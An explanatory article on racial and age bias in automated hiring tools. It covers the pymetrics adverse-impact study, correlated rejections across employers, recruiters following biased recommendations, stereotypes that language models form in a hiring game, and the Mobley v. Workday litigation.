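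Applicants assessed by the vendor, pymetrics, play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Because these assessments are not language models, the study is evidence about automated screening in general and can't show whether GPT or Claude is biased.

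The models did not recommend 41.8% of the applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. But the researchers couldn't see what the employers did next.

### The four-fifths rule

To check for adverse impact, US regulators divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If an employer selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, the impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio below four-fifths (0.8) counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

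An employer could breach the rule even if it treats identical applicants the same, because the groups who apply may differ in their qualifications. Most gaps found in matched-pair audits of résumés are too small to breach it on their own.

The result also depends on whether the calculation covers one job or many. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

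| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, against White applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, against Black applicants |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job breaches the rule, but the pooled figures show perfect equality.

In the real data, the pooled recommendation rates were 52.5% for Black applicants, 53.3% for Asian, 56.8% for Hispanic and 58.3% for White. The lowest ratio, Black to White, is about 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and corrected for multiple comparisons, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so pooling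 hid the problem mostly by averaging large gaps with many small ones, rather than by cancelling gaps in opposite directions.

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. The Stanford summary describes these as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures for applicants are 31% and 19%. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

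About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher. But the test compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. Picking the highest of several rates makes a gap easier to find by chance, and the correction doesn't account for this.

The study can't show why the gaps arose or whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before clients use it, but its checks did not guarantee equal results among real applicants. Pooling data from different positions and employers could also weaken official audits. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the worked example in its guidance appears to pool data this way.

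### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same people may be rejected by all of them. Among applicants for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The actual rate was still higher than chance when the researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate. Among applicants for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, although only 522 people applied for exactly ten.

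Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one poor session can count against the applicant in every pymetrics application during that period.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline and colleagues' experiment on large companies, where a mix of people and algorithms had screened the applications. They found that no more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce, and they suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. This comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who decided separately would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of ability, the researchers can't separate that effect from the effect of sharing a vendor.

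The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that shared applicants with those a person had chosen, the person had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. If the models had judged independently, 10 applications would have been enough.

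Language models could produce a similar pattern even if employers bought them from different companies. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that hiring preferences were correlated across models from ten providers. The resulting rate of exclusion by every employer ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. These figures come from multiple-choice prompts, so they show what could happen if employers relied on such answers, but they don't measure how often it happens.

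### Recruiters who see a biased recommendation

Many employers have a person review a model's recommendations, which might catch bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each person read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the test.

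The participants completed 1,526 of these tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The recommendations were simulated, so that the researchers could control the bias:

- no recommendation
- a neutral one, with one White and one non-White candidate
- a moderate bias, at rates taken from real embedding models, or the same rates reversed
- a severe bias, with candidates from only one group

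People chose White and non-White candidates about equally when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased towards either group, people's choices closely matched them. When the bias was severe, people followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

The 90% figure is how often White candidates made up more than half of a person's choices, not the share of chosen candidates who came from one group. A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so bias could affect only which group got the extra place. If the favoured group got it 90% of the time, 95% of its candidates would get an interview, compared with 55% of the other group's. The impact ratio would be about 0.58, far below four-fifths.

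The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker one. The experiment shows that people let a biased model decide between equally qualified candidates, but not that they would pass over a clearly better candidate. The participants were not necessarily professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results.

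Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates made people up to 13% more likely to select those whose race did not fit stereotypes about the job's status. The University of Washington's news release describes this less precisely as a 13% drop in bias.

Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more favourable to human involvement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared recruiters who searched for candidates themselves, an automated matching system, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the system's, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. This fits the Washington experiment, where people chose evenly until they saw a biased recommendation. The value of human review may therefore depend on whether recruiters form their own view before they see the system's recommendation.

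### Stereotypes learned from feedback

A model can also develop a bias while it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with a hiring game from research on how people form stereotypes. In the game, as described in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), the model assigns candidates to jobs and learns after each choice whether the hire succeeded. The candidates come from four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all are equally likely to succeed in every job.

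Suppose that 60% of doctors succeed whichever group they come from, and a model hires one Tufa doctor and one Aima doctor. There is a 48% chance that one succeeds and the other fails (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the model then hires only from the successful doctor's group, 60% of its hires will still succeed on average, but it will never collect the evidence about the other group that would correct its mistake.

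Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already argued that people can form false stereotypes in this way. The 15 language models in the newer study sorted the groups into separate jobs more sharply than people did. OpenAI's o3 sorted them most sharply, and within a model family the newer and larger models were usually worse. Most remedies had little effect, as with the anti-bias instructions in résumé tests. But explicitly rewarding the models for exploring reliably reduced the sorting.

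A matched-pair audit of a new model would miss this bias because it appears only after feedback. The risk is greater for a system that keeps a record of which hires worked out than for one that judges each résumé in a fresh session, with no past hires to learn from. The effect might be weaker with real résumés because they contain evidence about individual candidates.

### The Workday lawsuit

The best-known legal test of automated hiring in the United States is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Because Workday sells software to employers and does not hire these applicants itself, Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the claims (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

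In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step is low. A stricter review follows once the parties have exchanged evidence. That exchange was slow, and in a January 2026 order Judge Rita Lin criticised "troubling delays" and questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers would commit enough resources to finish it.

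On 22 June 2026, Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it, without deciding whether the discrimination occurred. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring this type of age claim (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

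The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court documents and a Reuters report, says that Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

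Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over contains no ages. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But applicants could be rejected or hear nothing at both kinds of employer even if the features were biased. It would be better to compare how often this happened to older and younger applicants at each kind.

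The court has decided only that certain claims can proceed. It has not decided whether the tools discriminated, whether Workday is legally responsible, or whether the applicants can ultimately sue as a group. The disputed features match, rank and resurface applicants and may not be language models, so even a final verdict might provide little evidence about the models in the audits.

### The data an outsider would need

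To measure what a language model does to real applicants, a researcher would need records that employers and vendors seldom share:

- the exact model, instructions and settings behind each decision, and the text the model received
- the model's answer for every applicant, including those it rejected
- what the recruiter saw, and who then got an interview and an offer
- applicants' race, sex, age and disability, where they agree to give them
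- the job and date, with an anonymous code that links one person's applications to different employers
- comparable decisions made without the model

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue for auditing the whole configured system, including its prompts, permissions and answer format, not just the model. They found little or no bias from candidates' names in four models, but the answer format affected how well a model recognised better qualifications.

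The last item on the list is necessary because adverse impact alone doesn't show the model's effect. Suppose an employer using a model selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If its recruiters had selected 26% and 40% of similar applicants without the model, the ratio would have been 0.65. The system would still fail the four-fifths rule, but the model would have narrowed the gap. Randomly assigning some applications to each process would show the model's effect most clearly.

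With the stored text, a researcher could also rerun real applications with only the name changed. Pymetrics's models always return the same score for the same input, which made the large simulation possible. Language models may give different scores, so the researcher would need to run each application several times, and to do so before the company retired the model.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained their data through a voluntary agreement with Pymetrics, which could ask them to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings. Their access ended in December 2025. They worry that results like theirs will discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. They therefore suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.
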